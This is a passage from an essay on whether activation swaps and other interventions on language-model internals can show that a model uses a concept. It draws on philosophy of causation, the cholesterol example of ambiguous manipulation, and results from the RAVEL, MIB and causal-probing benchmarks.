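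Supervenience seems to make every intervention on a concept fat-handed. Anything that changes the concept also changes the activations, and the activations affect the output. If the concept and its activations are different variables, the intervention has a path to the output that bypasses the concept. In that case, no swap could be a surgical intervention on a concept, however carefully the researcher chose the directions.

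Baumgartner and Gebharter's version of this argument is about mechanisms in biology. Their target is an account that the philosopher Carl Craver proposed in 2007, called mutual manipulability. According to Craver, a part of a system is relevant to what the whole does if a scientist can change the whole by intervening on the part, and change the part by intervening on the whole. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that moves when someone touches it. Cells in the plant release potassium ions, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. The argument runs as follows:

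1. The movement supervenes on the processes in the cells, so it can't change unless at least one of them changes.
2. Anything that causes the movement, such as a touch, must therefore also cause a change in the cells.
3. The movement doesn't cause the processes in the cells, or the other way round. These processes make up the movement.
4. So the touch must affect the cells by a path that doesn't go through the movement.
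5. Woodward's third condition rules out such a path. The touch is therefore not an ideal intervention on the movement with respect to the cells, and neither is anything else.

Since Craver's account requires ideal interventions on the whole, it would imply that the cells play no part in the plant's movement, which is absurd. The argument doesn't rule out interventions on the parts, such as applying a potassium-channel blocker to the cells to see whether the plant still moves. An activation swap is more like applying the blocker than touching the plant, because the researcher acts on the activations and measures what the whole network does. The problem returns only when the researcher describes the swap as an intervention on the concept.

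### Woodward's amendment

In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) replied to an older form of the worry, that if physical states do all the causing in the brain, mental states appear to cause nothing. Woodward thinks this argument is mistaken about what an experimenter should control for. It is unreasonable to demand that an experimenter change a mental state while holding fixed the physical states that realise it, because this is impossible.

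He therefore exempts realisers. In Baumgartner and Gebharter's reconstruction, every path from the intervention to Y must go through X or through a variable on which X supervenes, and a test of X doesn't have to hold those variables fixed. On this version of the third condition, a swap can be a surgical intervention on the country even though it changes the activations that realise the country, as long as it changes nothing else that affects the answer.

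Gebharter (2024) instead proposes that mental states supervene on physical states only probabilistically, which could make it possible to infer that mental states are causes. This doesn't help with a fixed alignment map, because such a map is deterministic.

Baumgartner and Gebharter found that the amendment creates a problem for Craver's account. A touch now counts as an intervention on the mimosa's movement, and the cells change when the movement does, so the theory implies that the movement causes the processes that make it up. To avoid this implication, they add the requirement that a cause must be able to change strictly before its effect. The claim that a concept affects an answer can meet this requirement, since the network computes its answer after the state that supposedly contains the concept.

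When a touch changes both the movement and the cells, the touch alone could explain why they change together, even if the cells were no part of the movement. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore recommend looking for more causes of the movement. If all of them also change something in the cells, the best explanation is that the cells' activity makes up the movement. A single cause that changed the movement but not the cells would count against this explanation.

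### Craver's reply and the response to it

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, answered that the critics had run together questions about what constitutive relevance is and how scientists find out about it. Their new view is that a part is relevant if it lies causally between the input that starts a process and the output that ends it. Three kinds of experiment can establish this, which are easy to translate into work on language models:

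- Provide the usual input and inhibit the part. The output should change or fail to appear. For a language model, this means giving it the prompt about Germany and removing the state that supposedly carries the country.
- Stimulate the part. The output should appear. Swapping in the state from the France prompt is an experiment of this kind.
- Provide the usual input and observe the part. It should be active when the output appears, as when a probe finds that the state varies with the country on ordinary prompts.

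The activity that the experimenter produces in the part must also be of the same kind as the activity in the third experiment, and their ranges must overlap. A swap that works only with values far outside the ordinary range would fail this requirement.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that this proposal turns the relation between a whole and its parts into ordinary causation, which Craver's original account was meant to avoid. They add that it can't show a part to be irrelevant. Craver and colleagues accept that a relevant part can fail their tests, so failing them doesn't show that a part is irrelevant. For example, removing one kidney doesn't disturb the body's regulation of its fluids, because the other compensates.

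Another of their objections applies directly to activation swaps. They construct a system in which the part responds to the input only under one background condition, and the output responds to the part only under other conditions. A scientist who happens to run the three experiments under different conditions will get all the right results, with matching values, even though the input never affects the output through the part.

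A language model could have a state that varies with the country only in multiple-choice questions and affects later layers only in open-ended ones. A probe trained on multiple-choice questions would find the country, and swapping or removing the state in open-ended questions would change the answer. But this state would never carry the country from the prompt to the answer. Baumgartner and Casini's remedy is to keep the background condition fixed, block the other routes from input to output, and check whether changing the input still changes the output. For a model, this means running all the experiments on the same kind of prompt.

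Their own theory keeps the idea that a whole and its parts cannot be separated. A set of parts makes up a phenomenon if the set has no unnecessary parts and every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one of them, however many causes scientists discover.

### Realisers and independent causes

Anyone judging a swap needs to know whether a side effect could have been avoided. Baumgartner and Casini mention Woodward's 2022 objection to calling the touch a common cause of the movement and the changes in the cells. Woodward thinks two effects of a common cause must be variables that someone could fix independently, and nobody could do that with the movement and the cells. They reply that their argument doesn't depend on calling the touch a common cause, because the movement and the cells are still different variables on different paths.

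Whoever is right about the label, Woodward's test is a good way to sort the side effects of a swap. A researcher can't set the country to "France" without changing the activations that realised "Germany", so that change isn't a flaw in the experiment. But a researcher can set c without changing r. When a swap changes both, r is an independent cause of the answer, and the result doesn't show that c had any effect. Eronen and Bringmann draw the same distinction when they say that their problem is independent of the one about wholes and parts. For example, the anger of someone who has resisted a cookie is a separate mental state and does not realise that person's self-control.

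The exemption for realisers would be easy to abuse. After a successful diagonal swap, a researcher could claim that c and r together realise the country, so that the change in r is no longer a side effect and the swap counts as surgical. To prevent this, the researcher should commit to the alignment map before seeing the result and test its parts separately. Swapping c alone leaves the answer at "Berlin", while swapping r alone changes it to "Paris", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that c and r together realise the country. Even with a sound alignment map, the result may be unclear, because several states may realise the same country but affect the answer differently, in which case setting the country is an ambiguous manipulation.

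## Concepts that can be set in more than one way

To conclude from a swap that a model uses a concept, researchers assume that the swap gives the concept the value it has on the source input. However, a model's state at the word "France" is different in "The capital of France", "She flew home to France" and "They lost the final to France", because the earlier words affect it. A swap copies only one of these states, so "set the country to France" doesn't fully describe what the researcher did. Unless all the France states affect the output in the same way, the result depends on which sentence the researcher happened to use.

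### Total cholesterol

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) describes the standard example of this problem, a hypothetical population in which cholesterol affects heart disease. Total cholesterol is a defined variable, meaning that it is a function of other variables. These are LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Total cholesterol is low if LDL and HDL are both low, high if both are high, and medium if only one is high. 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, and the two are independent, which gives the shares in the table.

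| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Suppose a doctor wants to set a patient's total cholesterol to medium. A drug that produces high HDL and low LDL gives the patient a 0.1 probability of heart disease. A drug that produces low HDL and high LDL gives a probability of 0.8. The rate in the whole population is 0.48, so the first drug protects the patient and the second does harm, though both set total cholesterol to medium. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous.

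Observing people whose total cholesterol is already medium doesn't settle the matter. Their rate of heart disease is

(0.32 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1) / (0.32 + 0.12) = 0.268 / 0.44 ≈ 0.61

This rate is an average over the mixes that occur naturally, so neither drug produces it. Among people with medium cholesterol, 73% have the harmful mix.

A randomised trial doesn't settle it either. If everyone in the treatment group took the first drug, the result would be 0.1, and if half the group took each drug, it would be 0.45. Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in the trial would show that the result depended on how the researchers had changed total cholesterol. They think the honest answer is to give both values or to say that nobody can tell. A researcher with some idea of how likely each mix of drugs is could also assign it a probability.

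*When the map is better than the territory* (2016) instead defines an intervention on a coarse variable as an average over interventions on the finer ones. With equal weights, setting total cholesterol to medium has a definite effect of 0.45. That is a reasonable forecast for a group in which half the patients get each mix, but it is wrong for any patient who takes one particular drug. An activation swap is like a single drug because it copies one particular state.

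### When the mix makes no difference

In their second example, Spirtes and Scheines change only the probabilities of heart disease. The probability is now 0.1 for low total cholesterol, 0.3 for medium and 0.8 for high, and both ways of reaching medium give 0.3. So the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease is determinate, and a doctor could predict it without knowing there are two kinds of cholesterol.

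The same manipulation is still ambiguous for another outcome. HDL also affects the risk of a second disease, which is 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low. Setting total cholesterol to medium could produce either risk. Whether a manipulation is ambiguous therefore depends on the outcome as well as the variable.

Researchers who infer causes from statistics usually assume that exact balances of this kind don't occur. This assumption is called faithfulness, and Spirtes and Scheines had to relax it to allow for their second example. In a trained network, though, such a balance needn't be a coincidence. Training penalises a model that gives France's capital correctly after one phrasing but not after another, so the later layers may learn to treat different France states alike. This gives some reason to expect determinate effects on the answers that training covered, but less reason elsewhere.

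Ordinary data can sometimes reveal an ambiguity that a trial would miss. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) connects ambiguity to a failure of screening off, which here means that other variables still help to predict the outcome even when we know someone's total cholesterol. In the first example, people with medium cholesterol have a 0.36 probability of heart disease if they have the HDL-related disease, and 0.77 if they don't. The HDL-related disease doesn't affect the heart, but it is a clue to which mix of cholesterol a person has. In the second example, the probability is 0.3 in both groups.

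A researcher can run a similar check on a language model without swaps, by taking prompts about France that ask the same question and testing whether another feature, such as the topic of the preceding sentence, still predicts the answer. If it does, the label "France" may cover states with different effects, though the feature could also influence the answer independently of those states.

### What makes an intervention well defined

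Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, proposes a general definition. An intervention on X is well defined for a study of X's effect on Y if it meets two conditions:

- X has a sufficiently definite effect on Y under ideal interventions, which are roughly those that meet Woodward's conditions.
- Researchers can reliably work out that effect from the intervention they actually have, directly or by some indirect method.

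Total cholesterol fails the first condition in a study of heart disease, and would fail it even without confounding or random error. Holding HDL fixed wouldn't solve the problem, because changing total cholesterol would then just mean changing LDL. The remedy is to replace total cholesterol with LDL and HDL as separate variables.

Results can also be inconsistent because the second condition fails. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman argued that interventions on obesity are ill defined, because reducing it through exercise would lower mortality more than reducing it through diet. Dong replies that exercise may also affect mortality by a route that doesn't go through obesity. In that case the interventions are fat-handed, but obesity may still have a definite effect, which researchers could recover by measuring the other route and subtracting its contribution.

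Woodward's criteria for choosing variables point in the same direction. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists seven of them:

1. There is a clear answer about what would happen if someone intervened on the variable.
2. Changing it has unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest.
3. Someone could, at least in principle, change it independently of the other variables.
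4. The variables obey the causal Markov condition, the standard rule that links causal structure to statistical independence.
5. The causal relationships are as close to deterministic as possible.
6. They remain stable when background conditions change.
7. The resulting diagram accurately represents what depends on what.

Rice objects that these criteria help only scientists who want causal explanations, and that in practice the available measurements and modelling techniques severely limit the choice of variables. The first objection matters little here, because the claim that a model uses a concept is causal. The second is more relevant, since researchers often test concepts like "country" because they can easily label prompts by country. Easy labelling is no evidence that the network sorts its own states by country.

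### The matching requirement in causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, imposes a similar condition. An alignment map π assigns a high-level value to each state of the chosen part of the network and can assign "France" to many states. Geiger and colleagues require the result to be the same whether the researcher intervenes on the network and then translates the outcome into high-level terms, or translates the intervention first and then carries it out in the high-level causal model.

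Now take a single base input and two states, z and z′, which both stand for "France". In high-level terms, swapping in either state is the same intervention, and the high-level model predicts one outcome for it. The network's two outcomes must therefore be the same after translation:

if π(z) = π(z′), then τ(outcome with z) = τ(outcome with z′)

Here τ translates the network's outcome into high-level terms, for instance by reducing a list of logits to the top answer. If one state gives "Paris" a probability of 95% and another 60%, the requirement still holds for the top answer but fails if the high-level model is supposed to predict the probabilities.

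When the requirement holds, an explanation is better if it ignores the differences between the states. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecks because the target is crimson would be misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Conversely, if two inputs that should have different high-level values produce exactly the same state, the proposed abstraction fails because the map can't give that state a single value.

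*Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) similarly allows researchers to group low-level variables only if they "work the same way" under the interventions that the theory permits. In an analysis based on swaps, the alignment map covers only states that some input produces. Researchers therefore have to check that the France states work the same way, but they don't have to check arbitrary lists of 896 numbers that no input produces.

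Some concepts can be set in several ways, none of them privileged. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes considers a variable that records whether A and B are the same or different. Changing either A or B can turn "same" into "different", and neither change is more natural. The same issue arises in the small network that Geiger and colleagues used to test DAS, where one hypothesised variable was whether the first two objects are equal. If the objects are shapes, for example, a triangle and a square are unequal, and so are a square and a pentagon. The hypothesis holds only if the network's later layers respond the same way to every unequal pair.

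Opinions differ on how often changing a coarse variable has the same effect regardless of how it is changed. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) suggests that in real life the effect usually depends heavily on the method. In its toy model, X₁ influences Y₁, and Y₂ influences X₂. X is the average of X₁ and X₂, and Y is the average of Y₁ and Y₂. Changing X through X₁ affects Y, but changing it through X₂ doesn't. Changing Y through Y₂ affects X, so even the direction of causation between the averages depends on which part someone changes.

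By contrast, *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) proves that averages can form an accurate causal model under certain conditions. For example, if every small variable has the same total effect on the outcome, it doesn't matter which of them moves the average. Neither result shows how the France states in a language model behave, so researchers have to measure it.

### Varying the source

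The matching requirement leads directly to a test, in which the researcher fixes the concept's value, varies the source and reports the spread of the effects:

1. Choose a base prompt, such as "The capital of Germany is", a part of the state to swap, and a measure of the output.
2. Collect many source sentences about France that differ in wording, topic, language and likely next word. Label them before running any swaps.
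3. Swap the state from each sentence into the same base prompt and record every effect separately.
4. Report the average effect, the spread, and the share of swaps that moved the output in the wrong direction.
5. Do the same with sources about other countries, and then with other base prompts.

The base prompt has to stay fixed within each comparison because the country hypothesis predicts different effects on different prompts. Repeating the same swap gives the same result, apart from rounding. If the effects of two France sentences differ by more than rounding error, the difference must therefore come from the states they supplied.

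The invented results below show why the average isn't enough. The numbers are changes in the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Berlin".

| Source sentence | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | +3.2 | +8.0 |
| The president of France | +2.9 | +7.0 |
| They lost the final to France | +3.0 | −1.0 |
| A cheese from the south of France | +2.9 | −2.0 |
| Average | +3.0 | +3.0 |

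"Set the country to France" has a fairly definite effect in network A, but in network B it moves the answer towards "Paris" or away from it, depending on the sentence. An experiment that used only sentences about capitals and presidents would have shown a strong and consistent effect in network B. If the negative effects had been as large as the positive ones, the average would have been zero, and a researcher might have concluded that the state doesn't matter. Dong warns of the same mistake in population studies, where a treatment that helps half the people and harms the other half can appear to have no effect.

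Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can hide the same problem because it is also an average. An IIA of 0.8 could mean that every France sentence works on 80% of base prompts, or that 80% of the sentences always work and the rest never do. Only an IIA of 1.00 rules out such differences, and only for the pairs that the researcher tested.

The general framework of Geiger and colleagues doesn't require an average. They mention an earlier proposal by Beckers and colleagues to use the largest mismatch instead. That would expose a single sentence with the wrong effect, which an average could hide, but in a large enough collection one strange sentence could determine the whole score. Publishing the full distribution of mismatches avoids both problems.

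How much spread is too much? A natural yardstick is the difference between countries. With equally many sources for each country, the variance of the effects splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between country averages + average variance within countries

If the matching requirement held exactly for this measure, the variance within countries would be zero. In practice, if it is small compared with the variance between countries, knowing the country is nearly enough to predict a swap's effect. If most of the variance is within countries, the label "France" is a poor predictor of the effect.

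Opiełka and colleagues ran something close to this test in their work on opposites, although they added averaged vectors to a state instead of swapping single states. They kept the relation fixed and varied the format of the prompts that supplied the vector. The concept vectors passed and the function vectors failed, judged by which answer gained the most probability on the "salty" prompt.

How much a pass shows depends on how varied the sources are. If every source is a version of "The capital of France is", a pass doesn't show whether the swapped activation represents the country or the next word, "Paris".

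### What a failed test means

A wide spread could come from the swap rather than the concept. Suppose the state from "The language of France is" also carries the request for a language, and produces "French" where the other sources produce "Paris". The researcher can repeat the swap while keeping the part of the state that carries the request at its base value. If the France sources now agree, the original swap was fat-handed and the country may still have a definite effect, as obesity may in Dong's example.

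If no such repair works, the concept may be too coarse. In network B, the sentences about capitals and presidents had similar effects, and so did the sentences about football and cheese. Perhaps the network has one kind of state for France as a political unit and another for France as a team or a place. The researcher should then replace "France" with these narrower concepts, as a cardiologist would replace total cholesterol with HDL and LDL.

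*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) offers a way to look for such divisions. It groups low-level states that have the same effect into a class, so setting the coarse variable means choosing any state in the class. But if a researcher calls every state that produces "Paris" a France state, those states are certain to pass the test on the sentences used to form the class. The researcher needs to describe the narrower concepts in a way that a person could apply to new sentences, then test them on those sentences.

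Concepts can be split too far, because a separate concept for every sentence would have perfectly definite effects but explain nothing. Dong accepts some inconsistency in exchange for simpler, more general variables. In one of his examples, the effect of biodiversity on an ecosystem's stability depends on how the species interact, but it may be definite enough among ecosystems with similar interactions. Similarly, "France" could be a good variable for encyclopedia-style prompts even if it is a poor one for football reports, provided that the researcher states this limit.

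The concept may also be well defined for only some outputs, like total cholesterol in the second example. All the France states might lead the model to answer "Paris" when asked about the capital but have conflicting effects when it is asked about the national anthem. The first result would support the claim that the state sets the country for questions about capitals, but the second would count against the claim that it sets the country in general.

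The worst result for the hypothesis is that the results vary as much within each country as between countries, no description sorts the sentences into consistent groups, and no output is the same for all of them. We would then have no reason to say that this part of the state sets the country. The model might still use the concept, because the country could be at another layer or position, or along directions that the chosen alignment map left out.

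## Other concepts changed by the same swap

Even if every sentence about Tokyo supplied a state with the same effect, a swap meant to change the country could also change other things. A model that reads "Tokyo" can output the city's country, continent, language and time zone, and the state at that word may carry all of them. A swap that changes several at once could violate the second premise of the argument from a swap to a concept, which is that nothing else that affects the output changes.

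### Why one state carries several concepts

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the layer 7 state of Llama2-7B, a 32-layer language model, at the last token of a city's name. From the same 4,096 numbers in that state, the probes identified the right continent 96% of the time, the right country 78%, the right time zone 68% and the right language 60%, for cities not seen in training.

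Each concept could have its own direction, but these directions need not be perpendicular. Suppose the country lies along direction u and the language along direction v, both of length one. A swap along u alone changes the state's value along v by

(v · u) × (u · (h_s − h_b))

Here h_b and h_s are the base and source states, and v · u is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the cosine is 0.3 and the source lies 10 units from the base along u, the swap also moves the state 3 units along the language direction. The later layers determine whether that is enough to change "French" to "Japanese".

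The search for directions can make a swap more likely to change other concepts. Most cities in Japan speak Japanese, and all of them are in Asia. If distributed alignment search (DAS) is trained only on questions about a city's country, nothing in the training penalises a direction that also encodes its language or continent. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, swapping more directions generally made a swap more likely to change the target attribute, but also more likely to change others.

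### How RAVEL scores a swap

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) is a benchmark for this problem. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The six attributes of a city are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. To score a swap meant for the country, a researcher does the following:

1. Select cities and prompts for which the model usually gives the right answers.
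2. Use some of them to find the part of the state that carries the country. Keep other cities, or other prompt wordings, for the test.
3. Run the model on a source prompt such as "Tokyo is a large city" and store the state at the city's name.
4. Swap the chosen part into a base prompt that asks for the country of Paris. The swap succeeds if the answer becomes "Japan". The share of successes is the Cause score.
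5. Make the same swap in prompts that ask for the other attributes of Paris. Now it succeeds if the answer stays right for Paris. The share of successes, averaged over the five attributes, is the Iso (isolation) score.
6. Average Cause and Iso to get the Disentangle score.

The outputs in this example are invented.

| Question about Paris | Answer RAVEL requires | Output after the swap | Success? |
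|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | Japan | Yes |
| Continent | Europe | Asia | No |
| Language | French | French | Yes |
| Time zone | Europe/Paris | Asia/Tokyo | No |
| Latitude | 49 | 49 | Yes |
| Longitude | 2 | 2 | Yes |

Cause is 1/1, Iso is 3/5, and Disentangle is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. The 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds, because making no swap at all would score 0.5, with a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1. A swap that turned every answer into Tokyo's would also score 0.5.

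The names of the scores vary between papers. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) calls the score for leaving another attribute unchanged "disentangle" and the combined score "isolation".

### Results on RAVEL

In the original experiments on Llama2-7B, whole-state swaps averaged 40.5% on new entities across all five entity types, and DAS averaged 56.5%. The best method, at 60.1%, was multi-task DAS, a version that Huang and colleagues introduced, which also trains the swap to leave the other attributes unchanged. The table shows their results for a city's country, in per cent, with an added row for making no swap.

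| Method | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 0 | about 100 | about 50 |
| DAS | 84 | 30 | 57 |
| Multi-task DAS | 66 | 83 | 74 |

The DAS swap worked on 84% of questions about the country, but it also changed or spoiled 70% of the answers about other attributes. Someone who tested it only on country questions would have missed these side effects and might have concluded that it isolated the country. Multi-task training removed most of the side effects, but the resulting swap changed the country less often.

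The extra training helped very little on verbs. The DAS swap for the past tense scored 92% on Cause and 12% on Iso. With multi-task DAS, Iso rose to 88% but Cause fell to 1%, so the other attributes were preserved mainly because the swap changed almost nothing. This may be because a verb's past tense, pronunciation and meaning all depend on which verb it is, and the state may carry the verb's identity instead of a separate value for each attribute.

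Among the attributes of cities, country and language were also hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude, but language and continent could be separated. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the entanglement is in the model. However, these methods select either individual numbers or linear directions, so they could miss a more complicated separation. The results also depended on the layer. For country, Iso rose from about 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16.

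*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), repeated part of the test on two newer models, using only country, continent and language. Half of the base prompts ask about the attribute that the swap targets and half ask about another, so leaving the activations unchanged again scores about 50%, or somewhat more if the two cities share an attribute. The table gives the average accuracy over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

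| Attribute | Gemma-2, DAS | Gemma-2, whole state | Llama-3.1, DAS | Llama-3.1, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (85) | 48 (62) | 75 (83) | 53 (62) |
| Country | 57 (67) | 49 (57) | 58 (64) | 47 (53) |
| Language | 62 (70) | 45 (56) | 63 (70) | 47 (57) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the attributes can generally be localised and disentangled. That seems fair for the continent. For the country, swapping at even the best layer gave the wrong result in about a third of cases, compared with about half when making no swap.

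They also tried sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained without labels to redescribe a state as a large set of features, few of them active at once. Selecting these features worked no better than selecting individual numbers from the state, although many researchers had hoped that each feature would correspond to one concept. For the country in Gemma-2, the best score was 56% with features and 65% with individual numbers. *C²R* (2026) describes a later training method that reduced other known faults in the features but left the RAVEL score about the same.

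### Other variables in MIB

MIB applies the same kind of test to variables that are steps in a computation. For multiple-choice questions, it tests the hypothesis that the model first finds the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. The source prompts change both the position and the letters, so swapping the position should produce a different output from swapping the letter. In Gemma-2, DAS swaps for the position produced the predicted output 93% of the time at the best layer, compared with 77% for whole-state swaps. This is good evidence that the model carries the position separately from the answer.

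The results for addition were much worse. On the base input 17 + 25, a swap that changes only the carried 1 to a 0 should turn 42 into 32. DAS produced this kind of change 65% of the time at the best layer of Llama-3.1, and 35% of the time in Gemma-2, which was no better than chance. The models may not have a variable for the carried digit, or they may not encode that variable along directions.

A third task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". The researchers tried to separate the position of the repeated name from its identity. They scored each swap by the squared error between the predicted and actual logit difference, so lower is better. For the name's identity, the error was 2.08 with DAS and 2.82 with whole-state swaps. However, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reports an error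 of 2.93 in its reproduction of the DAS result. The two DAS errors differ by more than the published gap between DAS and whole-state swaps, so that gap is weak evidence that DAS isolated the identity.

### Completeness and selectivity

Researchers have measured the same problem in causal probing, a related method that usually relies on a probe to decide how to alter a state. The altered state then goes through the rest of the model. An intervention is complete if it fully changes the target concept, and selective if it leaves other concepts alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both with validation probes, which are separate probes that play no part in choosing the intervention:

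completeness = 1 − d(target reading after, intended reading)

selectivity = 1 − d(other reading after, other reading before) / m

A reading is the set of probabilities that a probe assigns to a concept's possible values. The distance d is half the sum of the absolute differences between two readings, and m is the largest distance possible from the original reading. If an intervention should change a subject from singular to plural, and the probe then assigns "plural" a probability of 95%, completeness is 0.95. If the probability that another noun is plural falls from 90% to 60%, d is 0.3 and m is 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67.

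Canby and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, which they call reliability. In this example it is 0.78. The harmonic mean is zero whenever completeness is zero, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero, whereas it scores above zero on RAVEL's plain average.

Their experiments used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys ... the door", where the model has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target was the number of the subject, "boy", and the other concept was the number of "keys". In the data for the validation probes, the two were statistically independent, so that a probe couldn't use one noun as a clue to the other. These are three of the six methods they tested, at BERT's final layer:

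| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: push the state across a linear probe's boundary | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP: remove the directions that reveal the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

No method did well on both measures at every layer. Methods that follow a nonlinear probe were the most reliable in the first nine layers, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three. Stronger interventions were usually more complete, until selectivity fell. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this risk "collateral damage" to other representations and points out that it makes any change in behaviour hard to attribute.

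Across methods, the more reliable interventions tended to reduce BERT's accuracy more, as expected if BERT uses the subject's number. But the gradient-based methods reduced accuracy most at settings beyond their most reliable ones, where selectivity was much lower. A less precise intervention can therefore have a larger effect on the output, which is a reason not to treat effect size alone as evidence that the model uses the concept.

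An intervention that scores high on both completeness and selectivity still may not have changed the intended concept. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, tested a method that moves the state in the direction that raises the logit of one word, such as "are", and lowers that of another, such as "is", without using a probe to choose the intervention. On the same kind of sentences in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at the final layer, its completeness was 0.94 and its selectivity 0.81, compared with 0.95 and 0.65 for AlterRep. The method is designed to change the next word, yet a probe for the subject's number detects an almost complete change. At the final layer, such a probe may not distinguish a change in the subject's number from a change in the verb that the model is about to produce.

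### Checking a swap with probes

To find out whether an activation swap changed other concepts, a researcher can use a check that Yetman recommends and Harding builds into her test of whether a model uses a concept. For a swap meant to change only the country, the researcher trains probes for the language, the continent and any other concept that might affect the answer. After confirming that the probes work on new inputs, the researcher compares their readings of the base state before and after the swap.

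If the language probe no longer reads the language correctly after the swap, Yetman takes this to suggest that the same vehicle carries both concepts and that they are inextricably tied. One failed swap is not enough to show this. The DAS swap for the country disturbed most answers about other attributes, but multi-task DAS found directions in the same model that disturbed far fewer.

Passing the check isn't conclusive either. A linear probe multiplies the state by a list of weights, w. A swap along the directions in P changes the probe's reading by

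w · PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

If w is perpendicular to all the swapped directions, this is zero, whatever the swap does to the rest of the model. The model may represent the language along two directions, with the probe reading one and the later layers using the other. In the earlier example with c and r, which always agree on ordinary prompts, a probe for the next word could use only c and therefore not detect a change in r.

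Another problem is that researchers train probes on states from ordinary inputs and then apply them to altered states, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Canby and colleagues think this may explain the poor scores for methods that remove a concept, since no sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural.

The opposite error is to reject a swap because of a change that doesn't affect the answer. Huang and Chang's image model still carried the count of shapes in states that no longer affected its answer, so a probe could detect a harmless change there. Restoring the language to its base value after the swap would show whether the answer "Japan" depends on the change in language.

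RAVEL avoids this error by testing the model's answers, but it tests them on other questions. If the swap also changes the model's answer from "French" to "Japanese", it has moved something the model uses to answer questions about language. This doesn't show that the language helped produce "Japan" when the model was asked about the country.

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) combines the two approaches. It measured selectivity by having an altered model write a translation, feeding that translation into the unaltered model, and applying probes to the resulting states. The probes therefore read states from ordinary runs, but they can detect only changes that appear in the translation.

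These checks cover only the concepts the researcher thought to include. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how changing one behaviour affected each of 67 behaviours, and noted that a side effect can appear only if the prompts allow it. A country swap could likewise pass every check on geography and still change the model's tone or the language it answers in.

### Side effects and consequences

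RAVEL counts some changes as failures even though a surgical intervention should produce them. A city's country determines its continent, so if a swap sets the country of Paris to Japan, a model that works out the continent from the country should answer "Asia". On Woodward's account, this isn't a flaw in the intervention, because the change happens through the country. In the invented example, the answers for the continent and time zone followed the country, so a perfectly surgical swap could have produced the score of 0.8. To score 1.0, the swap would have to leave the model treating Paris as a city in both Japan and Europe.

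That combination isn't necessarily a mistake. If the earlier layers have already stored the continent separately, changing the country afterwards should leave the continent unchanged. Whether the continent should change depends on how the network computes its answers, not on geography. Huang and colleagues point out that two benchmarks for editing facts in language models cover what one attribute entails about another, whereas RAVEL concentrates on separating attributes. They also describe the changes that even multi-task DAS couldn't prevent as "seemingly unavoidable ripple effects".

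MIB's high-level causal model has separate variables for country, continent and language, and assumes that none of them affects another. A low score could mean that the swap had side effects or that this assumption is false. The country scored lower than the continent, which fits the idea that changing a country has more consequences. But there are also far more countries than continents, so the country may be harder to set for that reason alone.

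The order of changes within the network can help separate the two explanations. All parts of a state at one layer and position exist at the same time, so a change to one part can't cause a change to another. If a probe finds that the language has changed in the swapped state, the swap must have changed it directly. If the language changes only in later layers, the change of country may have caused it, but so may something else that the swap changed.

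We can test this by choosing the source cities carefully. Take the base prompt "People in Tokyo speak" and swap in the activations that supposedly represent the country, first from Toronto and then from Montreal. Both cities are in Canada, but most people speak English in Toronto and French in Montreal.

| Answer with Toronto | Answer with Montreal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | The language follows from the country |
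| English | French | The swap also carries the city's own language |
| Japanese | Japanese | The swap doesn't affect the language |

A model might associate Canada with both languages, so one pair of cities wouldn't be enough. The researcher should repeat the test with other countries, and with pairs such as Vancouver and Halifax, which share a country and a language but not a time zone.

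## Internal states the network never reaches by itself

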